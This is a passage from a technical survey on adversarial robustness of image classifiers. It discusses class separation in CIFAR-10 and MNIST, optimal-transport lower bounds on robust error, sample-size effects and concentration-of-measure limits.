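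Yang and colleagues point out both properties and add that the bound needs ε to be at least 2η, the distance between the two class means of a weak feature. (They write r for η, so their condition is ε ≥ 2r.) They argue that the usual radius in the image datasets is much smaller than r. But the two uses of r are not comparable, because in the artificial distribution 2r is the distance between the class means of one feature, whereas in the image datasets it is the distance between the two closest images from different classes. Two classes of photographs may be far apart by the second measure even if the average value of each pixel hardly differs between them.

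The classes of the artificial distribution would look widely separated if one measured the closest pair of inputs with different labels in a sample. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, half from each class, two inputs with different labels are within 4 of each other only if none of their 10,000 weak features differs by more than 4. The chance of this is about 3 in 10²¹ for each pair, and there are 625 million pairs. The smallest distance is thus almost certain to exceed 4, which is more than 60 times the attack radius of 0.06. In CIFAR-10 the ratio is about 7. Yet no classifier on the artificial distribution can combine 99% clean accuracy with more than 19% robust accuracy. Shifting the weak features of any input by 0.06 gives an input that the other class could also have produced, but there are so many possible inputs that a sample this size will almost certainly not contain both members of such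 a pair. Photographs are not Gaussian noise, and their classes may really be separated, but the measured gaps alone cannot establish this.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real images by training linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixel values, to distinguish fives from sevens in MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain strength. The result is consistent with their explanation, but it concerns a very simple family of classifiers on a dataset where more complex networks lose hardly any clean accuracy.

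### When the classes meet

Two mathematical papers from 2026 study two-class problems with no gap between the classes. Both assume that inputs occur throughout the space and that the probability of each label changes continuously across it. Inputs from both classes occur near the boundary, so even the Bayes classifier makes some errors on unaltered inputs.

Morris and colleagues proved that the most robust classifier's boundary lies within a distance of order ε of the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth. If it has corners, the bound is of order √ε. An attack succeeds on inputs within ε of the classifier's boundary, so a shorter boundary exposes fewer inputs. At a corner, the robust classifier can shorten its boundary by rounding off the tip. Rounding at a scale s reduces robust error by order εs and increases clean error by order s³, because the cut-off area is of order s² and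 the probabilities of the two labels there differ only by order s. The two effects balance when s is of order √ε.

The loss of clean accuracy can be much smaller than the shift of the boundary. Close to a smooth Bayes boundary, the two labels are almost equally likely, so predicting the less likely one adds few errors. A shift of order ε increases the error rate by order ε² per unit of boundary area.

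For photographs the bound is probably too loose to be useful. In the smooth case its constant is typically proportional to the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the number of dimensions times the attack radius is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, while no two images can be more than 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance. The constant's remaining factor, which depends on the data, would have to be below about 0.01 for the bound to rule anything out. The theorem does not cover the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, because that distribution's strong feature takes only two values. Morris and colleagues describe that example as a conflict for linear classifiers, although the 19δ bound holds for every classifier.

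*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) compares a classifier's error rate under attacks limited in ℓ2 distance with the Bayes classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs. Up to a factor of two, the difference is the sum of the classifier's extra error on unaltered inputs and the probability that an input lies within the attack radius ε of a point with a different label. The paper then derives the smallest difference that any method can guarantee for all distributions satisfying its conditions. One part of this minimum shrinks as the sample grows, and the other depends on ε and remains even if the distribution is fully known.

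The second part is of order ε when few inputs have nearly equal label probabilities. Otherwise it can shrink more slowly than ε, because the more likely label may switch back and forth over short distances. In each small region, a classifier can either ignore the switch and mislabel the region, or follow it and leave inputs near an additional boundary vulnerable to perturbation. Zhang and colleagues obtained the rate by balancing these two errors.

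They also proved that, for a range of attack radii, no method can achieve the best rates for both clean and robust error. In their one-dimensional example with an attack radius of n^(−1/2), where n is the sample size, the best guaranteed robust error exceeds the Bayes error by an amount of order n^(−3/8). If the method must also achieve the best clean rate, the excess is of order n^(−1/3). Both amounts tend to zero as n grows, and their ratio, n^(1/24), grows very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is about 1.8 for a million examples.

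## The lowest robust error that any classifier could reach on a dataset

A single conflicting pair rules out a perfect classifier but barely lowers the highest robust accuracy a classifier can reach. If one cat and one truck among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images conflicted, a classifier could mislabel the cat and still be robustly correct on the other 49,999 images, for a robust error of 0.002%. The lowest robust error on a dataset therefore depends on how many errors all the conflicts together force a classifier to make. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal calculated this minimum for two classes in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*.

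### Counting the unavoidable errors

Suppose a dataset has n images of cats and n of dogs, and an edge joins every cat and dog that lie at most 2ε apart. No classifier can be robustly correct on both images joined by an edge. But the number of edges can be far larger than the number of errors, because one image can have many edges. If one cat is joined to a thousand dogs, a classifier that is not robustly correct on the cat can still be robustly correct on all thousand dogs.

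A matching is a set of edges in which no two edges share an image. Let M be the number of edges in the largest matching. Under attack, every classifier gets at least one image in each of these edges wrong, and since the edges share no images, it gets at least M of the 2n images wrong.

Some classifier also achieves this minimum. It has to give up enough images that every edge loses at least one end. By the König–Egerváry theorem, the smallest sufficient set has exactly M images when all edges run between two groups, as they do here. No two of the remaining images conflict, so some classifier is robustly correct on all of them. Hence

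lowest robust error = M / (2n).

The table gives three examples with four images per class (n = 4), each consisting of a single value, and ε = 0.031.

| Cats | Dogs | Conflicting pairs | M | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50–0.55 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50–0.45, 0.50–0.55 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50–0.45, 0.50–0.55, 0.58–0.55 | 2 | 25% |

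In the first example, the lowest robust error is one image in eight, or 12.5%. In the second, the cat at 0.50 conflicts with two dogs, but accepting an error on this cat resolves both conflicts. In the third, the conflicting pairs 0.50–0.45 and 0.58–0.55 share no image, so two errors are unavoidable.

For two classes, M is also the number of images that adversarial pruning removes, so pruning a training set and computing its lowest robust error are the same calculation.

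The percentile that Huster and colleagues measured gives a rough upper limit on the lowest robust error for all ten classes of CIFAR-10. Since 95% of the images are at least 0.392 from the closest image of another class, at most 5% can be in conflict at radii below 0.196. A classifier can be robust on the rest, so the lowest robust error is at most 5% even at six times the usual radius.

### The transport formula

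Bhagoji and colleagues obtained their result from optimal transport, the mathematics of the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Here the task is to move the distribution of cats onto the distribution of dogs. Moving a cat onto a dog that it conflicts with costs 0, and every other move costs 1. If C is the lowest possible average cost, then

lowest robust error = (1 − C) / 2.

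In a finite dataset, M of the n cats can move without adding to C, so C = 1 − M/n and the formula becomes M/(2n). In the first example above, C is 3/4 and the error is 1/8. The formula assumes the two classes are equally common. It also applies to whole distributions, and it covers every possible classifier, so no neural network of any size can have a lower robust error.

### Two-class experiments

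Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10 (classes 3 and 7 in each dataset). They took 2,000 training images from each class, computed the distances between all 4 million pairs of images from opposite classes, and found the best matching at a range of radii. They also trained networks adversarially and attacked them on the same data.

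| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius at which the bound leaves zero | Largest ℓ∞ radius at which robust training worked | ℓ2 radius beyond which training did not converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so all images conflict and the lowest possible error is 50%. For the two black-and-white datasets, the bound is almost always zero at smaller radii. For CIFAR-10, it rises above zero only at more than six times the usual radius, although the closest pair in the full training set already conflicts at 0.106. According to Bhagoji and colleagues, the ℓ∞ value of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 is the largest radius at which any defence of the time had worked.

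The ℓ2 experiments allow a fuller comparison, because the bound rises gradually with the radius. The networks had a higher robust error than the bound, and the gap widened as the radius grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. The true gap could be larger, since the attack may have missed some successful changes to the images. The gap can't come from a failure to generalise, because the networks' error and the bound were computed on the same training data.

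Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that training stopped converging because perturbations at large radii bring much of the data close to the boundary. Conflicts between images cannot be the reason on CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues measured an ℓ2 distance of 2.83 between the closest differently labelled images in its training set, so there are no conflicts up to a radius of 1.41 and can be very few at 1.5.

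### What a bound of zero leaves open

A bound of zero means that the sample contains no conflicting pairs, but it does not limit the error on images outside the sample. Averaged over many samples, the bound cannot exceed the lowest robust error for the full distribution, because the best classifier for the distribution can also be applied to every sample. The average can be far below that error.

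Gaussian data make the difference easy to calculate. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the transport problem exactly for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ. If the features are independent with standard deviation 1 and the attack is limited in ℓ∞, their solution is

lowest robust error = Q( √( Σᵢ max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)² ) ),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. An attack of radius ε reduces the useful part of each feature by ε and erases features whose mean is smaller than that.

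With 10,000 of the weak features from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, each with a mean of 0.03, the lowest error any classifier can reach without an attack is Q(3), or 0.13%. It rises to Q(1.5), or 6.7%, at an attack radius of 0.015, and to 50% at 0.03. But in a sample of 50,000, inputs with different labels are so far apart that the matching bound almost certainly stays at zero up to a radius of 2.

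### Three or more classes

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) extended the calculation to any number of classes in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*. With more than two classes, more than two images can conflict at once, and a classifier that randomizes its answers can have lower robust error than every classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image.

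Three images from different classes, each at ℓ2 distance 1 from the others, show how the lowest robust error depends on the attack radius and on whether the classifier can randomise. At radii above 0.577, an attacker can move all three images to the centre of the triangle, where a classifier can be right about only one of them, so the lowest robust error is 2/3. At radii between 0.5 and 0.577, the attacker can move any two images to the same point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier still gets at most one image robustly right, so its error is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can choose between the two possible labels with equal probability wherever two images can meet, so it is right about each image half the time and its error is 1/2.

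To find the lowest error in general, Dai and colleagues assign each image v a number q_v, the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst allowed change. If an attacker can move several images from different classes to the same point, their q values can add up to at most 1, because the classifier's probabilities at that point add up to 1. The lowest robust error is one minus the largest average q these constraints allow. Finding it is a linear program, for which reliable solvers exist. With two classes, the lowest error is again M/(2n), and randomising the classifier doesn't reduce it.

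The minimum error is hard to compute because there are so many constraints. For the full CIFAR-10 training set at an ℓ2 radius of 3, Dai and colleagues counted 3 million conflicting groups of three images and 10 million groups of four. They therefore left out the larger groups. Dropping constraints can only lower the computed error, so the result is still a valid lower bound. In this case, the groups of three and four did not change it. Dai and colleagues also computed an upper bound from sets of images on which a classifier without randomisation can be robust. The two bounds are nearly equal at small radii. The upper bound rises sharply from a radius of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so the true minimum is less certain beyond these values.

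*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) presents two algorithms for the same problem. The first lists the groups that can conflict and solves the linear program for those. The second is a version of Sinkhorn's algorithm. It adds a term that spreads the weight over many groups, so that repeated rescaling is enough to find a solution. Its result is always somewhat below the exact value, but it remained usable at radii where the linear program took too long.

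They tested both on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 100 images from each of the ten classes, using ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. Allowing groups of three as well as pairs hardly changed the bound while the error was below 30%. For four classes with 50 images each, they could also solve the full problem, and pairs alone gave the same answer in almost all cases up to an error of about 30%. Above that, the differences were largest for ℓ∞, because any three images that conflict pairwise in ℓ∞ also conflict as a group. The attacker moves each pixel value within an interval, and if three intervals overlap pairwise, they have a point in common. For three such images, using only pairs gives a minimum error of 1/2, while the true minimum is 2/3.

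Trained networks are much farther from the lowest possible robust error with several classes than with two. Dai and colleagues trained a large network with TRADES on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. At a radius where that minimum was near zero, the network's error on its training images was still about 60%, compared with 67% for always answering "plane". Larger networks helped only slightly at small radii and not at all at larger ones.

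They also compared the lowest possible robust error for all ten classes with the error of the best certified networks on a public leaderboard. A certified network has a proof that, for a given share of images, no allowed change to the image alters the label the network assigns.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Robust error of the best certified network | Lowest possible robust error, training set |
|---|---|---|---|
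| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0 |

These gaps probably overstate how far the networks are from the minimum. A certificate can fail for an image even when no attack on it would succeed. Leaderboards also normally use test images, whereas the minimum applies to training images.

The zeros in three of the four rows must be rounded. The closest differently labelled images conflict once the radius reaches 1.20 on MNIST and 1.41 on CIFAR-10, so some error is unavoidable, but it is too small to appear in the results.

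### Bounds on the training loss

Networks are trained to minimise a loss other than the error rate, usually the cross-entropy −log q, where q is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Because −log q is never smaller than 1 − q, the lowest robust error is also a lower bound on the cross-entropy under attack, but a loose one. At q = 0.1, −log q is 2.30 and 1 − q is 0.9.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives the exact minimum for cross-entropy and several other losses. For cross-entropy, the constraints on conflicting groups stay the same, but one maximises the average of log q instead of the average of q.

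Error rate and cross-entropy treat conflicts differently. If one cat conflicts with three dogs, misclassifying the cat gives the lowest error rate, 0.25. Under cross-entropy, giving the cat's correct class a probability of 0 would make the loss infinite, since log 0 is minus infinity. The lowest average loss is 0.56, reached by giving the correct class a probability of 1/4 for the cat and 3/4 for the dogs.

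They also studied a family of losses between these two, controlled by a number α that is 0 for the error rate and 1 for cross-entropy. On 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, the bound rose with α at every radius, and limiting groups to two or three images had little effect at small radii. Under ℓ∞ the bound rose in steps, because the distances between digits cluster around a few values. At large ℓ∞ radii their solver did not converge for cross-entropy, but the loss with α = 0.75 still gave a valid bound on cross-entropy, tighter than the one from the error rate.

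## What distances in a finite sample say about all images

A minimum distance above 2ε between classes and a computed error bound of zero describe only the images in one dataset. A classifier that is robust and accurate on the whole task needs the same gap between the complete classes, and Yang and colleagues can only assume that gap exists. They argue that such close images from different classes must at least be rare, since the test sets contain none.

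### How much the test sets show

No CIFAR-10 test image lies within 2ε of a differently labelled training image. If the 10,000 test images are a random sample, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images lie that close to a differently labelled training image. If the share were larger, the test set would almost always contain at least one such image.

This figure bounds the distance between classes only for the 50,000 training images, but a conflict in the full distribution can involve any possible image. Suppose a possible photograph of a cat lies within 2ε of a certain photograph of a dog. That cat photograph is almost certainly not among the 5,000 cats in the training set, so the measurement misses the conflict. The measured distances could look the same even if every dog photograph had such a counterpart.

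The reply does support the possibility of high robust accuracy on these test sets. But the classifier that achieves it may differ between test sets, and solving the task requires one classifier that works on all of them.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, distinguish the robustness a training method reaches with unlimited data from the robustness it reaches with a finite sample. Yang and colleagues draw a conclusion about the distribution from only a sample of fixed size.

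### The same measurement with random labels

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random and compared the smallest ℓ∞ distances between differently labelled images with those under the true labels.

| Dataset | 2ε | Training to training, random labels | Training to training, true labels | Test to training, random labels | Test to training, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
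| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.737 | 0.290 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.125 | 0.212 | 0.098 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.224 |

MNIST and CIFAR-10 stay above 2ε in both measurements. SVHN stays above it between test and training images but not among the training images, and Restricted ImageNet falls short in both. Yang and colleagues note that Restricted ImageNet contains some photographs more than once. Copies with the same true label do not count as a close pair, but random labels can put them in different classes. The SVHN distance of 0.012, only 3/255, probably also comes from near copies.

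Yang and colleagues conclude from the control that real classes are better separated than random ones. The minimum distance between classes is larger with true labels in every comparison, 3.2 times as large for the MNIST training images and 1.7 times for those in CIFAR-10. At larger radii, this difference decides whether the classes pass the test. At a radius of 0.3, MNIST images with random labels include conflicting pairs, but those with true labels do not. In the CIFAR-10 training set, conflicts begin at 16/255 with random labels and at 27/255 with true labels.

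The control also shows that passing the 2ε test at this radius is no evidence that the complete classes are separated. With random labels, nothing connects a picture to its label, so the classes overlap completely. In a ten-class dataset, no classifier can then label more than about 10% of new images correctly, with or without an attacker. Yet the shuffled CIFAR-10 images have no conflicting pairs at the usual radius, so by the theorem a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists for them. The estimate that fewer than 3 in 10,000 new images lie close to another class is also the same as with the real labels.

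The remaining evidence is the difference between the true and the random labels, and near copies may explain part of it. Two shots of the same animal usually have the same true label, so a comparison between true classes leaves them out. In CIFAR-10 with random labels, the closest pair of a test and a training image is closer than the closest pair of training images, although there are fewer than half as many test-training pairs. This would be surprising if the closest pairs were unrelated photographs, but it is consistent with the duplicates that Barz and Denzler found between the two sets.

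In CIFAR-10, shuffling the labels lowers the mean distance to the closest differently labelled image from 0.479 to 0.476, which is less than one pixel-value step of 1/255. In MNIST, the mean falls from 0.990 to 0.902. Handwritten images of the same digit tend to resemble each other pixel by pixel, while photographs of the same kind of object hardly do.

### Why a few points in many dimensions lie far apart

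Suppose each image consists of d numbers drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The chance that two images differ by at most t in a given number is 2t − t². Their ℓ∞ distance is at most t only if this happens for all d numbers, which has probability (2t − t²)ᵈ. For t = 0.1, this probability is 19% when d = 1, 3.6% when d = 2, and about 4 in 10¹⁵ when d = 20.

A set of 50,000 such pictures contains 1.25 billion pairs. The next table gives the distance t for which we expect exactly one pair to be t or less apart. This is roughly the distance between the closest two pictures.

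| Independent numbers per picture | Approximate distance of the closest pair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000004 |
| 2 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.42 |

If each of these pictures gets one of ten labels at random, the closest pair with different labels is hardly farther apart than the closest pair overall, because nine in ten pairs have different labels. For pictures made of 20 independent numbers, that distance is about the same as the 0.212 in CIFAR-10. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since photographs are not made that way. But classes that overlap completely can show a wide gap in a sample of 50,000, as with the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues.

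### How many images would reveal an overlap

The same reasoning gives a rough rule for how the smallest distance shrinks as a dataset grows. Assume that two classes overlap and that the images in the overlap vary in d independent ways (the intrinsic dimension). For small t, the chance that two images are within t of each other is then proportional to tᵈ. The number of pairs among n images is proportional to n². One expects about one pair within t when n²tᵈ is constant, so the closest pair is at a distance proportional to

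n^(−2/d).

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates the dimension d of the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class at about 20. With d = 20, halving the smallest distance takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many images. Reducing it from 0.212 to 0.062 takes about 200,000 times as many, or roughly 10 billion images. The result depends strongly on d.

| Intrinsic dimension | Growth needed to halve the distance | Growth needed to get from 0.212 to 0.062 | Total images |
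|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 times | 440 times | 22 million |
| 20 | 1,000 times | 190,000 times | 10 billion |
| 30 | 33,000 times | 84 million times | 4 trillion |

The classes certainly overlap in the randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, but the smallest distance between classes would still have to halve from 0.125 to reach 2ε at the usual radius. With d = 20, the first conflicting pair would not appear until the set had about 50 million images.

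This heuristic makes several doubtful assumptions. It assumes that the images are drawn independently, but real datasets contain repeated scenes. It also assumes that the dimension is the same at every scale. Camera noise changes every pixel slightly, so at distances of a few steps of 1/255, photographs vary in far more than 20 ways, and the smallest distance would shrink more slowly. The estimate of 20 is also too low unless the sample is very large, and a higher dimension would again slow the shrinking.

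Most importantly, the rule assumes that the classes overlap, so it cannot show that they do. Low intrinsic dimension even gives a reason to expect that they don't, because two 20-dimensional sets placed at random in a 3,072-dimensional space almost never intersect, just as two random lines through a room almost never meet. But the classes are not placed at random, and one can imagine a series of possible photographs that leads from a car to a truck in small steps. Even if the classes don't intersect, they may still be very close to each other.

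The closest pair also shows only some kinds of overlap. Jammalamadaka and Janson derived the limiting distribution of the smallest distance between random points. According to *Maximum interpoint distance of high-dimensional random vectors* (2023), the closest pair usually lies in the bulk of the data rather than among outliers. If cats and dogs overlap only among unusual photographs, the sample will contain few images from the overlap, and an even larger sample will be needed before a conflicting pair appears.

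The CIFAR-10 minima, 0.27 for 10,000 images and 0.212 for 50,000, allow a rough check of the rule. With d = 20, it predicts a fall from 0.27 to 0.23. The actual fall, to 0.212, corresponds to a dimension of about 13, which would reduce the images needed for a first conflict to about 160 million. However, a minimum can easily vary by a tenth from one sample to the next, so two values are not enough to determine the dimension. They also cannot show whether the classes overlap, because in either case the smallest distance falls as the sample grows, until it comes near the true gap if there is one.

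### Photographs outside the benchmarks

A reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected that "no real world data" have well-separated classes. Benchmarks consist of selected pictures. Other photographs vary in lighting and lens, and other objects usually hide part of the labeled object. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the authors responded, but wrote that the response had answered only some of these concerns.

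Classes can vary widely and still be separated. Poor light brings them closer, because multiplying all pixel values by a factor multiplies every distance by the same factor. At 29% of their brightness, the closest differently labelled pair in CIFAR-10 would be less than 16 steps of 1/255 apart, and an attacker with the usual radius could make the two identical. Any two pictures so dark that no value exceeds 16/255 form a conflicting pair, whatever they show. So the class of all possible cat photographs is not separated from that of dogs, and step 2 can hold only for a narrower distribution, such as the pictures that people post online and a dataset's makers accept.

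Hidden objects, by contrast, lower the best possible clean accuracy as much as the best possible robust accuracy. If a cat is completely behind a sofa, the photograph can be identical to one in which a dog is behind it, and no classifier can be right about both. The two kinds of accuracy conflict only if there are images that a classifier can tell apart but that lie within 2ε of each other, for instance because the tip of an ear is faintly visible in a dark corner. The reviewer's examples make such images plausible but don't show how common they are.

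Yang and colleagues concede that curated benchmarks "may lead to a false sense of security" and that real tasks, such as driving a car, are much more complicated. They write that some dogs may look like cats, but that the standard datasets mostly lack such pictures. They also note that accuracy averaged over all classes can hide errors in a class with few images. The overall share of images near another class can likewise hide a concentration of them in one class. If such images make up 0.03% of all images but most of them belong to one rare class, a robust classifier could fail on much of that class.

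The objection limits how far the result extends beyond benchmarks. It does not explain the measured trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because networks trained for robustness lose clean accuracy even on CIFAR-10, where the images are curated.

### When larger samples approach the wrong value

For attacks with a fixed radius, the lowest robust error computed from a sample need not approach the true value as the sample grows. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give an example that shows why. It has three equally common classes, each a single point in the plane: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the two coordinates (the ℓ1 distance), and the attacker's radius is 1.

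Every two of these points are exactly 2 apart, and the attacker can move all three to (0, 0), so the lowest robust error, which Kim and Kwon call the optimal adversarial risk, is 2/3. If the third point is moved left by 1/n, it is 2 + 1/n from each of the others, and the attacker can no longer make it coincide with either. Only the first two points still conflict, so the lowest robust error is 1/3 for every n, even though the distributions come arbitrarily close to the original one as n grows.

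Kim and Kwon note that the risk can jump only upwards at the limit, so any error in an estimate based on nearby distributions makes the risk look too low. Random samples can also make it look too low. For example, two classes could be spread evenly along parallel lines exactly 2ε apart in Euclidean distance. Each point conflicts only with the point directly opposite, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%. But a random sample almost surely contains no exactly opposite points, so the error computed from it is 0 at every sample size.

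Both examples need distances of exactly twice the radius. If the radius is even slightly larger, the nearby distributions in the first example reach 2/3 once n is large enough, and large samples in the second contain conflicting pairs. The slow appearance of close pairs therefore matters much more than the jump for CIFAR-10, where the closest pair is well beyond the attacker's reach.

Kim and Kwon avoid the jump by replacing the fixed radius with a cost that rises smoothly with the size of the change, such as (distance/ε)ᵖ with p above 1. For such costs they prove that the robust classifiers computed from growing samples have a subsequence that converges to an optimal classifier for the full distribution. They also bound the extra robust error of a classifier fitted to n images. When the number of pixel values, d, is three or more, this bound shrinks like n^(−1/d). For CIFAR-10 this factor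 is still 0.996 with 50,000 images, so the bound has barely shrunk. For data in a bounded region, they replace d with a number just above the data's intrinsic dimension. If that number were about 20, halving the main term would take about a million times as many images. The real error may fall faster than these upper bounds.

Another of their theorems, again for smooth costs and under a uniqueness condition, shows that the computed risk varies between samples around its average by an amount of order 1/√n. For 50,000 images, that is about 0.4 percentage points, ignoring constants. The average may differ from the risk for the full distribution, so two samples can give nearly the same value and both be far off. For the same reason, the similar distances in the training and test sets are weak evidence about the complete classes.

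### Measurements that would test the assumption

The most direct test is to measure the smallest distance between differently labelled images at many sample sizes. As the sample grows, this distance must level off at the true gap if the complete classes are separated, but it keeps falling if they overlap. Between 5,000 and 50,000 images, the rule for d = 20 predicts a fall of about a fifth, and measuring this reliably would require averaging over many random subsets. If the smallest distance between images with the same label keeps falling while the distance between differently labelled images levels off, the levelling is due to the classes and not to noise or the pixel format.

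Counting close pairs would use more of the data than taking the minimum distance. With true labels, no two differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images are closer than 0.212. With random labels the minimum is 0.125, so at least one pair with the same true label is closer than 0.212. Yang and colleagues do not report how many such pairs there are. If they are only a few near copies, the gap between true and random labels is weak evidence of class separation. But if d is 20 and the pair at 0.125 is an ordinary one, the rule for close pairs predicts about 35,000 pairs closer than 0.212. With random labels, nine in ten of them would have different labels. With true labels, none of them would, which would be strong evidence that classes are separated at this scale.

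Much larger datasets could also reveal an overlap, but at d = 20 even 50 million images would only halve the smallest distance in CIFAR-10. Generative models, programs trained to produce new pictures like those in a dataset, could supply any number of images, but these would show how separated the model's own classes are, which can differ from the separation of the real classes. A model may produce a dog when asked for a cat, and the resulting close pair would be due to the wrong label. It may also produce less variety than the real world, which would make the classes look farther apart than they are.

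A deliberate search for close pairs needs far fewer images. One could photograph cats and dogs with the same pose, background and dim light, or ask a generative model for two pictures that are as similar as possible but that people still label differently. A single pair within 2ε would prove that the complete classes are not separated. It would not show how often such pairs occur, which determines how much robust accuracy a classifier must lose.

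## Theoretical and estimated limits on robustness for images

Some researchers argue that the distribution of images itself limits robustness, whatever the classifier or training method. Their most general argument is that if a classifier makes a few mistakes, then in some high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to one of them, a property called concentration of measure. This argument does not require differently labelled images to be close together.

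### Concentration on a sphere, a cube and a generator

Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072-dimensional space, with one dimension for each value in a CIFAR-10 image.

1. The squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√3072, or 0.018. Whichever direction one calls "up", nearly all points lie close to the equator.
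2. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the points, and these form a cap at the bottom of the sphere. The cap contains the points whose "up" coordinate is below −0.042.
3. An attacker who can move a point by 0.084 can push every point with a coordinate of up to 0.042 into the cap. That is 99% of all points.
4. Among all regions that contain 1% of the points, a cap has the fewest points near it. Every other error region of this size is therefore also within 0.084 of at least 99% of the points.

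Two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart, so the attacker needs to move a point only 6% of that distance. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 1% robust accuracy.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved a result of this kind for spheres in 2018. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues later covered the sphere and the cube, for classes that need not be evenly spread. For Gaussian data there is an exact formula. If an error region has probability α, the share of points within ℓ2 distance ε of it is at least

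Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) + ε ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With α = 1%, the share reaches 99% at ε = 4.65, however many features there are. The formula also gives a limit for the cube of all possible pictures. Converting Gaussian numbers into evenly spread values between 0 and 1 shrinks distances by a factor of at least 2.5, so if photographs were spread evenly over pixel space, any 1% error region would be within 1.86 of 99% of them. Two random pictures would be about 23 apart, and the usual ℓ∞ attack can move a picture by up to 1.74.

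Photographs are not spread evenly over pixel space, since a random point in it looks like noise. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) used the more realistic assumption that pictures come from a generator, a function that turns a list of Gaussian random numbers into a picture. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, moving the numbers by 4.65 moves the picture by at most 4.65 × L, so a classifier that is wrong on 1% of the generated pictures has an error within that distance of 99% of them. They estimated the smoothness of generators trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and derived approximate limits for all classifiers. Zhang, Chen, Gu and Evans extended the approach in 2020 to generators that produce each class separately. These limits hold for generated pictures, which may differ from real ones.

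### Imperfect classifiers on separated classes

The concentration theorems use a slightly different definition of a successful attack, in which the classifier's label for the altered image must differ from that image's own true label. No attack can succeed against a classifier without errors, so the limits apply only to imperfect classifiers. This definition agrees with the usual one as long as small changes leave the true label unchanged.

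Concentration and class separation cannot both hold for the whole distribution. If all cat images together make up 10% of the distribution and lie more than ε from every other class, then the region within ε of a cat image still contains only 10% of the distribution. On the sphere, by contrast, almost every point is close to any region of that size.

Each class could still be concentrated separately. Suppose the cats lie evenly on a sphere of radius 1 and the dogs on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, again with 3,072 axes. A classifier that divides them at radius 1.15 makes no errors, and no change smaller than 0.15 causes one. But any classifier that is wrong on 1% of each sphere can be made to misclassify 99% of the points by changes of at most 0.11, so it has almost no robust accuracy despite its 99% clean accuracy. If images were like this, Yang and colleagues' argument would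 be correct but of little practical use.

### Measuring concentration in image datasets

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to test this on real images. They looked for an error region that contains at least a given share of the images, with as few other images as possible within the attack radius of it. For ℓ∞ attacks, they covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They fitted the boxes on half of the images and measured the result on the other half.

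*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) repeated the search with half spaces, which are simpler regions. A half space contains all images for which some weighted sum of pixel values is below a threshold. On Gaussian data with 784 features, a region containing 50% of the data is known to expand to at least 84.13%, and the half-space method found one that expanded to 84.18%. Every region the box method found expanded to cover all the test points.

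The table gives the share of test images in the best error region found, followed by the share within the attack radius of it.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
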